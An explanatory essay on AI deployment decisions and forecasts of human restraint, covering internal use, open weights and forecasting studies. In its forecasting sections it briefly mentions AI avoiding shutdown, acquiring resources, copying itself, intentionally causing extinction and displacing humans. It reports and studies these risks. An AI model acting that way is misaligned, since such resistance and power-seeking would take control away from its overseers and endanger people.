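# Will Humans Choose to Deploy Ever More Capable AI? Forecasts, Incentives and the Means of Restraint

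## What it means to deploy an AI system, and who decides

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use. This includes releasing it to the public, giving chosen customers restricted access, and using it inside the company that made it. Whether companies can build very capable AI is a separate question from whether people will use it widely and be able to decline the dangerous uses. Forecasters who agree that such AI will probably arrive this century disagree sharply about what people will then do with it.

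The arguments mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2025 the testing organisation METR estimated that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. Developers also give them work that the safety of later models depends on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that companies now use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight internally.

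### Four decisions

Deploying AI involves at least four decisions, although people often speak of it as one: whether to train a model, whether to use it inside the company, whether to release it to others, and whether to give it authority over real tasks. Different parties make these decisions, and saying no to one can leave the others open. An invented model, Larch, from an invented company, Alder, shows how the answers can differ.

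The first step is training. A model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well on its examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and that development costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Alder's executives and investors decide whether to spend the money. They cannot be sure what the model will be able to do, since new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably. Larch turns out to be exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, which is useful both to people who repair software and to people who want to break into it.

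Alder then uses Larch to work on Alder's own code. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own unreleased model for real work such as research or coding. Alder makes this decision, and outsiders may never hear of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public use. Staff may run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model alter experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. The paper cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

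A company might stop at internal use for reasons that have little to do with caution. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be used anywhere else. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour. A model that can do part of their job helps its owner get ahead of competitors, and keeping the model private may protect that lead. The argument rests on incentives and company statements, because there is little public information about what these companies run internally. But if it is right, an unreleased Larch could be Alder's most heavily used model, and anyone who counted only public releases would overestimate how much developers were holding back. Internal use also affects which products appear later and how soon, which is why Kwon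 and Casper place it "upstream" of release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside oversight of internal use is limited, and proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and management controls apply.

Release gives outsiders access to a system. Alder might let a dozen banks and software firms use Larch to look for flaws in their own systems, and later sell subscriptions to anyone. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that developers largely made these release decisions themselves, with no standards body to define a responsible release.

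Adoption is the uptake of an available AI system by people, firms and governments, and it may be quick or slow. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside one company), when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster. So an AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

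Another decision is what Larch may do without human approval. At one of Alder's customers, a bank, an engineer at first reads Larch's reports and makes the repairs by hand. Later Larch writes the repairs and the engineer approves each one. Eventually the bank lets Larch change the live payment system overnight, and nobody checks the changes until morning, if at all. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system act or decide with little or no human review of each step. The bank makes that choice, perhaps without holding a meeting about it. An army's cyber unit faces a similar choice with higher stakes if it considers letting Larch attack an enemy's networks without an officer approving each target.

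Regulators can attach conditions to any of this, though their laws do not all use "deploy" in the same way. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines it as making a model available to a third party, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Alder's own use of Larch would therefore not count as deployment in California. But a large developer must still publish a framework describing how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and must regularly send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties to assess and report leave the decision with the developer. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover the danger from a federal military unit's lawful use of Larch.

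European law divides the roles differently. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops an AI system and supplies it, while a "deployer" uses one under its own authority. The bank is thus a deployer, and Alder is its provider. "Putting into service" includes supply "for own use", which suggests that the European Union's AI Act covers at least some internal deployment. How much it covers is unsettled, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as one of the most challenging questions about the Act.

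### The ladder of release

Developers can release an AI system to different degrees. Solaiman sorted systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from those whose existence a developer might keep secret to those anyone could download in full. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. The table adapts these scales to Larch, starting with internal use.

| Step | Who can use Larch | What Alder can still take back |
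|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Alder's staff, and other AI systems at Alder | All access |
| Selected partners | A few chosen organisations, through Alder's servers | Access, one partner at a time |
| Public application | Anyone with an account, through Alder's website or app | Access for one user or for everyone |
| Paid programming access | Customers who connect their own software to Larch, and sometimes adapt the model | Access, at the price of breaking customers' products |
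| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing from existing copies |
| Fully open | Anyone, with the training data and code as well | Nothing from existing copies |

A developer gives up much of its control when it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. While Larch runs only on Alder's computers, Alder can close an account, add a filter, switch the model off or repair it for every user at once. It can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. Websites that host the files can delete them, which hinders casual misusers, but determined people will find copies elsewhere and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The European Commission's page defines the recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take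 it out of service or disable its use. Alder has no practical way to do any of these with a downloaded copy.

There are still good reasons to release a model's weights. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely, hospitals can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt one. Openness also spreads power over the technology beyond a few rich firms, a benefit Solaiman weighed against the need to limit harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

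The earlier steps are less reversible than they look in the table. Alder can stop using Larch internally, but the code Larch wrote remains, and so does any successor it helped train. A bank that has built its night shift around Larch will object when Alder withdraws it. Competitors with paid access can train a cheaper model to imitate Larch's answers, a technique called distillation, and that model will keep working after Alder closes their accounts.

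Weights can also leak before a developer intends to release them. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Even if Alder's security were perfect, the public could still get a model like Larch, because other developers are working on similar ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Keeping Larch closed may therefore give banks and software firms some useful months to repair their systems, but it only delays public access to such a model unless other developers hold back too.

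### Costs to others, and the trouble with holding back alone

People may go ahead with a use that leaves people worse off overall partly because the harm falls on somebody else. Economists call harm from a decision an externality when it falls on people who did not make that decision. A household that heats its rooms with an old wood stove saves money while the neighbours breathe the smoke. If criminals use Larch to break into a hospital, the patients suffer a loss that may never appear in Alder's accounts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, causing the victims psychological and social harm. They also argue that companies have less reason to spend money on safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

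Rivalry adds a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back, though all would do better if all held back. When people in the front rows of a concert stand up to see better, those behind them have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Alder may believe that Larch needs three more months of testing, but if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, Alder loses customers and the public gets a poorly tested model anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure among firms, and a similar one among countries that see AI as economically and strategically important. The pressure can also affect information sharing. Sarma and colleagues expect that a company may be reluctant to measure and disclose, on its own, how far AI has automated its research.

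The distinction affects which remedy is needed. Making Alder pay for the damage at the hospital would give it a reason to be careful even if it had no competitors. A company that already wants to wait needs some assurance that its rivals will wait too.

### Two expectations

Some expect that people will see the danger of more capable AI and hold back from deploying it. Executives and generals do not want to lose control of their systems, customers avoid products that harm them, and governments already restrain profitable industries. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cites medicines, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight effectively reduces risk.

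The opposing expectation is that usefulness and rivalry will drive deployment. The same paper says that as autonomous AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy it widely and reduce human checks on its decisions, or lose to competitors who do. The paper presents this as a warning rather than a forecast, and asks governments to prepare powers to license, restrict and halt the most capable systems.

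Each expectation is more plausible for some decisions than for others. Restraint is easiest to imagine when one company must decide whether to publish the weights of a plainly dangerous model, because publication can't be undone and everyone will know whom to blame. It is harder to imagine at the bank, where each small extension of Larch's authority saves money and seems safe because the last one went well. Thousands of organisations will face that choice separately, and most will never have to announce what they decided.

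## Two forecasting studies and their split over deployment

In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which people estimated the danger from AI and defended their estimates to others who disagreed. In the second study, both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. They still differed more than a hundredfold on the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or ruin it for good, and about fivefold on the chance that people would develop such AI without deploying it widely. Given these estimates, their disagreement about deployment cannot explain their disagreement about catastrophe.

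### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The others were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. (The summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two figures are probably swapped.) Participants worked in teams through four stages of discussion and revised their forecasts as they went. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good write-ups.

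Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward care in forecasts for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast, predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and scored well if those predictions were close. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. The method may also favour people who know one another. Superforecasters beat the experts at it because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts.

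The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The organisers counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, and the median chance given for AI causing that by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Different views on how soon AI would advance explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' estimate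 to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, though these ratios are rough because only about two dozen experts answered. Even when told to assume very capable AI, the two groups still disagreed about what it would do and what humans would let it do.

The teams argued about how people would respond to AI. Those with low forecasts thought people would see the danger and keep control of anything that mattered. One team wrote, "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI." Another argued that faster decisions gain nothing in nuclear warfare, which has long delays built into it, while an AI that misread a sensor could start a war. These forecasters also expected regulation to follow if AI became a risk. One suggested that the countries where most AI researchers want to live could pass laws steering research in safer directions.

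Those with high forecasts thought that people would give up control for convenience. One team expected that "we will hand over responsibility for efficiency and convenience", until AI could make decisions about the systems people depend on. Another team also looked at nuclear weapons and came to the opposite conclusion, that armed forces would bring AI into the decision to respond faster to a suspected attack, mistakenly believing it less likely than a person to launch by accident. The pessimists doubted that regulation was possible. Some feared that there would be no time for it. If a developer made a model four times larger and unexpectedly got general intelligence, companies and society might not be ready. Others pointed to short-term profit and to how strange the threat seems beside cancer and car accidents, which also need attention.

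The two nuclear arguments are compatible, since it may be foolish to give AI a part in launch decisions and generals may do it anyway. The low forecasters' best examples were also the easiest cases for restraint, and their argument is weaker for gradual delegation like the bank's to Larch. The high forecasters were considering such everyday uses as well as military ones.

### Eight weeks of argument

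The two groups' views barely converged during the tournament, and some people blamed its design. Peter McCluskey, who took part, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when most of it should have gone to a few central ones. Other participants described low effort and some absurd answers in comments on Hadshar's summary. One reader pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

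The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more debate. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the format an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and find evidence that would change their minds. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

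Eleven of the 22 participants were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected this group to put the risk above 10%. They had begun their search for its members with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

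Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's position. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them, so it is hard to blame the disagreement on misunderstanding.

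The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start of the study to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The skeptics and the concerned group nearly agreed about capability. The skeptics' median chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains, and proposed to settle whether it had arrived by polling a panel of American economists.

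### Developed, but not widely deployed

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also ran a survey that divided the possible futures up to 2100 into 11 mutually exclusive outcomes. One was "Powerful AI is developed but not widely deployed", whether because of "coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment, or some other reason", provided that the AI "does not cause extinction". The median skeptic gave this outcome a 20.4% probability, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

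| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI not developed | 12% | 10% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| Deployed, and human well-being is high | 38% | 13.5% |
| Deployed, and well-being is middling | 10% | 25.5% |
| Deployed, and well-being is low because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Deployed, and well-being is low without anyone intending it | 1% | 2.5% |
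| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |
| Sum of the medians | 91.5% | 78% |

Non-deployment was thus the skeptics' second most likely outcome, behind a world in which people use powerful AI and live about as well as they do now. The skeptics' forecasts varied considerably, though, and at least a quarter of them gave non-deployment a probability of 4% or less. The concerned group was more united, and at least three-quarters of its members gave it a lower probability than the skeptics' median.

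Rosenberg and colleagues gathered the skeptics' reasons from written comments and three follow-up interviews. The reasons included that powerful AI might cost more than it was worth and that society might decide against it. One skeptic, under the alias Blake, warned against looking only at technical advances, because people will decide what to do with them through politics and regulation.

The skeptics wrote most about how slowly AI would be adopted. Blake argued that new technology takes longer to spread than its enthusiasts expect because people are attached to the old kind and generations differ in how readily they change. Ash, another skeptic, applied the point to whatever AI might invent, since a new machine or weapon also has to be built and distributed. Several skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. The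 argument about slow adoption impressed some of their opponents, including Quentin, on the concerned side, who called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point.

These reasons cover very different futures. In one, governments agree to keep a dangerous technology off the market. In another, the technology is safe enough but too expensive to run. In a third, companies have not finished installing it by the end of 2099. All three count towards the 20.4%, and nobody asked participants how they divided their probability among them. So the figure is an upper limit on the deliberate restraint the median skeptic expected under this heading, and the true amount could be far smaller.

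The organisers also left "widely" undefined. If a company used powerful AI for nearly all its own research but never sold access, a forecaster could reasonably say that powerful AI was not widely deployed. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used internally in this way, which could carry serious risks. A skeptic who gave 20.4% could therefore still have expected companies to use powerful AI internally.

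### The arithmetic

The medians give a rough idea of how often each group expected powerful AI to come into wide use once it existed. The calculation divides the chance of non-deployment by the chance of development, and subtracts the result from one:

- Skeptics: 1 − (20.4 ÷ 90) = about 77%.
- Concerned: 1 − (4 ÷ 88) = about 95%.

The concerned forecasters' figure is about 1.2 times the skeptics' figure. The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 167.

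Deployment has the largest possible role if a catastrophe can happen only when powerful AI is widely deployed. On that assumption, the concerned, who put the overall chance of wide deployment at 84% (88 minus 4) and the risk of catastrophe at 20%, expect about 24% of worlds with wide deployment to end in catastrophe. The skeptics put the chance of wide deployment at about 70% and the risk at 0.12%, so they expect catastrophe in fewer than one in 500 of those worlds. The two groups still differ by a factor of nearly 140 on the risk once powerful AI is widely deployed. For non-deployment to explain the whole gap, the skeptics would have to put the chance of wide deployment at about one in 200.

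Combining medians gives only a rough result, because the middle answer to one question may come from a different person than the middle answer to the next. One person's probabilities for the 11 outcomes, which cover every possibility, must add up to 100%, but the group medians add up to 91.5% for the concerned and 78% for the skeptics. We can't tell which outcomes the skeptics' missing 22 points belong to. The organisers also had to discard one skeptic's answers on four of the outcomes because of a mistake in the question. If each group's medians are scaled up to 100%, the probability that wide deployment follows powerful AI is about 70% for the skeptics and still about 95% for the concerned group, a ratio of nearly 1.4. The calculation also counts every extinction as a case of wide deployment, although an AI might cause one from inside a laboratory. None of these corrections brings the ratio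 close to 167.

A small difference between the groups on one question can still matter if they differ on many. The skeptics tended to think extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, and differences over the probability of each step multiply. Five steps on which the groups differed by a factor of 2.8 each would produce the whole gap. But the groups differed by a factor of only 1.2 on non-deployment, so it would be one of the steps that contribute least. The widest split in the survey is over whether AI will intentionally cause extinction, which the concerned gave a 12% chance and the skeptics about one in 5,000.

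### Restraint after deployment

Expectations about human restraint could explain much more of the gap if they include how people deploy AI and what they do when it causes harm. For example, a government may allow AI in offices but keep it out of weapons, or a company may release a system and withdraw it after an accident. Both would count as wide deployment in the survey, yet the restraint in either case might prevent a catastrophe.

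There is good evidence that the skeptics were thinking along these lines. The Forecasting Research Institute lists four main sources of the disagreement, and one is how well each group expected society to respond to dangers from advanced AI. The others are how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything relevant, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Blake thought humans have "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned believed. Hank, another skeptic, expected people to shut AI down if it behaved in increasingly harmful ways.

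The concerned group doubted this because of incentives. Zoe argued that if everyone expects AI to bring great wealth, access to the best models becomes a strategic advantage and countries find it harder to agree on safety measures. Riley saw strong economic, political and academic reasons to keep developing AI whether or not anyone had learned to make it safe. Teshi called the leading laboratories reckless for neglecting easy precautions.

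The two groups differed widely on when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never". So the median skeptic expected powerful AI within the century, thought it would probably come into wide use, and still expected humans to stay in charge for centuries. That confidence rested partly on technical expectations, such as slow progress in robotics and AI that remained more of a tool than an agent, and partly on an expectation that people would refuse to hand over control. The organisers did not ask a question that would separate the two, so the study cannot measure this broader kind of restraint.

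One skeptic did come to doubt it. This participant's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly because they were uncertain how AI would develop and partly because they suspected AI tools might become so useful that humans are "unable to live without them". People would then be less likely to regulate AI or keep it out of places where it could do harm. This participant's final estimate was also the median for the 11 skeptics.

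### Would new policies settle the argument?

The main purpose of the 2023 study was to find cruxes, questions whose answers should change someone's view of a larger question. From about 250 ideas the organisers chose 33 for forecasts of ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, usually by 2030, and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out the risk if it did not happen, using the rule that the two cases must average out to the person's present estimate:

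Present risk = (chance of the event × risk if it happens) + (chance of no event × risk if it does not happen)

For example, someone who puts the present risk at 20%, the chance of an event at 35% and the risk after that event at 28% must put the risk without it at 15.7%.

Several of the questions were about government restraint. The table gives the median answers. The medians in a row may not fit the formula exactly, because they may come from different people.

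| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, skeptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens, if not | Skeptics' risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5%, 3% | 9%, 21.75% | 0.09%, 0.10% |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| US carries out at least four of 12 listed policy ideas (ten-minute forecast) | 65%, 15% | 20%, 22.86% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
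| US carries out at least five of the same 12 (one-hour forecast) | 36%, 50% | 18%, 27.77% | 0.10%, 0.14% |
| International body on AI standards that includes the US and China | 25%, 15% | 17%, 22.22% | 0.10%, 0.12% |

The concerned group would cut its estimate by more than half if a pause were enforced, but thought such a pause very unlikely. The median skeptic gave it a 3% chance and would lower their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.09% if it happened. Many skeptics expected dangerous AI only after 2100, so a pause would mostly confirm their view that there was plenty of time.

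The testing requirement bears most directly on deployment, but it would not have changed the median person's forecast in either group. This surprised the organisers, because people discuss the idea so often. Each forecast took no more than ten minutes and came with little explanation. The question also did not specify whether the requirement would be strict or demand almost nothing.

The 12 policy ideas came from a list that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. For the median pair of opponents, learning whether the US had adopted four of them would widen the disagreement by about 7%, probably because the concerned would worry more if it had not, while the skeptics would not change their views. The one-hour version, which required five policies, would leave the disagreement almost unchanged. The best crux in the study was whether evaluators would find that AI could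 copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and learning the answer would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of nearly 23.

The skeptics trusted society more, yet on four of the five policy questions they gave the lower chance of government action by 2030. They did not expect AI to be very dangerous by then, so they had little reason to expect strong laws. They trusted people to react once harm became visible, and that is hard to test while nothing terrible has happened.

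Participants may have thought the policies useful even though their estimates changed little. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster may treat a new law as evidence about the conditions that led to it. If Congress passes strict rules on AI, the rules may reduce the danger, but Congress may have acted because AI had become frightening, and the two effects can cancel out. Participants did respond this way when asked about developers disabling one of their own expensive systems after it had sought power. Both groups' median estimates of risk rose in that case, although presumably everyone would want the system switched off.

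Real events changed people's estimates more than the hypothetical ones had. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates over the eight weeks, and three of them cited that reaction or the prospect of regulation as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because an agreement to slow or stop AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and deciding that at least the EU and the US were fairly likely to adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. The third went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the danger more seriously than expected. This third person's estimate was the concerned group's median both before and after, so the fall in the median reflects only that person's revision.

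These revisions are better evidence than anything in the table that expected restraint affects estimates of risk. They also raise doubts about the study's method, because the concerned had mostly predicted that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates. A skeptic also lowered an estimate, from 3% to 2%, partly because regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source work and so slow the technology.

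### How far to trust the numbers

Much of the 167-fold gap is due to recruitment. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and with only 11 on each side, inviting a few different people could have changed any of the medians. In the 2022 tournament, which had many more participants and no such selection, the experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. A modest difference over deployment would explain a larger share of that smaller gap, though still a minor one. But the tournament did not ask about non-deployment, and it would be rash to assume that the 20.4% and 4% apply to its participants.

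The answers were also unstable. On the policy list, the concerned group's median fell from 65% in the quick forecast to 36% in the slower one, while the skeptics' rose from 15% to 50%, even though the later question set a higher bar. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe after escalating warning shots, meaning two AI disasters of increasing size, fell from 37% in the quick round to 17% in the slow one. One concerned participant said 90% and another 6%. These forecasts suggest that even people who worry about the same danger disagree about whether a disaster would frighten people into restraint, which is one of the main questions such a study could help answer.

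Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and a good record on those does not establish good judgement about something so different. Errors about rare events are also very hard to detect. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in 10,000 will seem accurate for a long time.

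Rosenberg and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They write that there is "no evidence that anyone can do this well", and that participants often called their own forecasts extremely speculative. They offer a set of questions that mostly resolve by 2030 and will show which side was better at predicting the near future. They leave open how much that should count in judging the two sides' forecasts for 2100.

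The objection is strong against anyone who treats 0.12% or 20% as a measurement of the danger. It is weaker against the comparison with deployment, which concerns what these people believed, whether or not their figures were right. The skeptics thought powerful AI would probably be widely used and that humanity would survive, so their low estimates of risk did not depend mainly on AI staying out of wide use.

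Some participants also denied that policy depends on the exact number. Blake wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity call for the same response, since both are "too damn high". When the tournament asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. This argument is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore the risk because the estimates disagree. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to keep a valuable system off the market, because the government needs an estimate of the risk to weigh against the large benefits it would give up.

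## Recent expert panels and opinion polls on restricting AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has since recruited a much larger group of forecasters, and in 2026 it asked them when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would do so by 2030. In a poll that autumn, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so many would probably approve of such a restriction. But the forecasters also expect Americans to use AI for far more of their work by 2030.

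### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched this panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, asking a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month. Early on, the panel had 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute repeats some questions to see whether views have changed. In the first three waves, the four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts, although people often assume that economists doubt AI and industry staff oversell it.

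Some of the panel's questions will be resolved using published statistics. The answer on work hours will come from a later edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study chosen by experts the Forecasting Research Institute appoints, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the panel's question. No statistic can settle whether artificial general intelligence exists, so the panel's own opinion will decide that question. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that it existed, and 2050 as the median date if they did.

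In the first wave, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected that an expected vote share is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

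### Even odds of a restricted release

In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also said 50% by 2030. The experts' figures imply a one-in-three chance over the next two years if no government has acted by 2028, and an even chance over the next four if none has acted by 2030. Both work out to about one in six a year, so the typical expert does not seem to expect a particular moment at which governments must act or lose the chance.

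Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. They also thought the EU might act first, because Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, was due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments have less need to step in if companies hold back dangerous models themselves. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a technology and seldom forbid its publication in advance.

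The late forecasters' argument also shows that AI could be restrained in many ways without the government acting as the question defines it. If a company withholds a model, the government has no release to block, and a law that keeps AI out of weapons might not affect any release. An American export-control directive of June 12 did not count because the models it covered had already been released. But a single restricted release would count, even if the developer kept using the model for its own research. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether powerful AI in general will stay out of wide use, an outcome to which the median skeptic in 2023 gave a 20.4% chance.

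Forecasters are less confident of restraint that would slow the whole field. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports the views of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether required by law or chosen by companies, would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A one-month delay seemed much easier, and some forecasters thought companies' existing precautions might already have caused one.

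The Swift forecasters disagreed most about longer delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Much of this disagreement came from different views on how fast China would catch up if the US slowed down alone, and whether the two countries could make a deal. The forecasters thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI, but less able to cause a major delay.

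### Whether it would take a disaster

The panel's forecasts suggest that most of its members do not think a warning shot (a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe) is necessary for a single restricted release, although people often say that governments will act only after one. In the same wave, the institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

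Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. For the median expert, the chance of a major harm event by 2031 is therefore about 16% (62% × 25%). Even if every such event led to a restriction, this would account for less than a third of the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030. The calculation is rough because it combines medians, and a smaller incident might also frighten a government into acting. Still, many panelists seem to expect officials to respond to what a model can do before it has done great harm.

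Disasters may matter more for stronger measures. The Swift forecasters thought that a long slowdown would probably need government action to bind all the companies near the frontier, and that such action was more likely after an AI-caused catastrophe. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held an earlier workshop with the Future of Life Institute in 2023. Participants gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the US would limit the computing power used to train AI, or 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. To count as moderate, a disaster only had to lead a head of state or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

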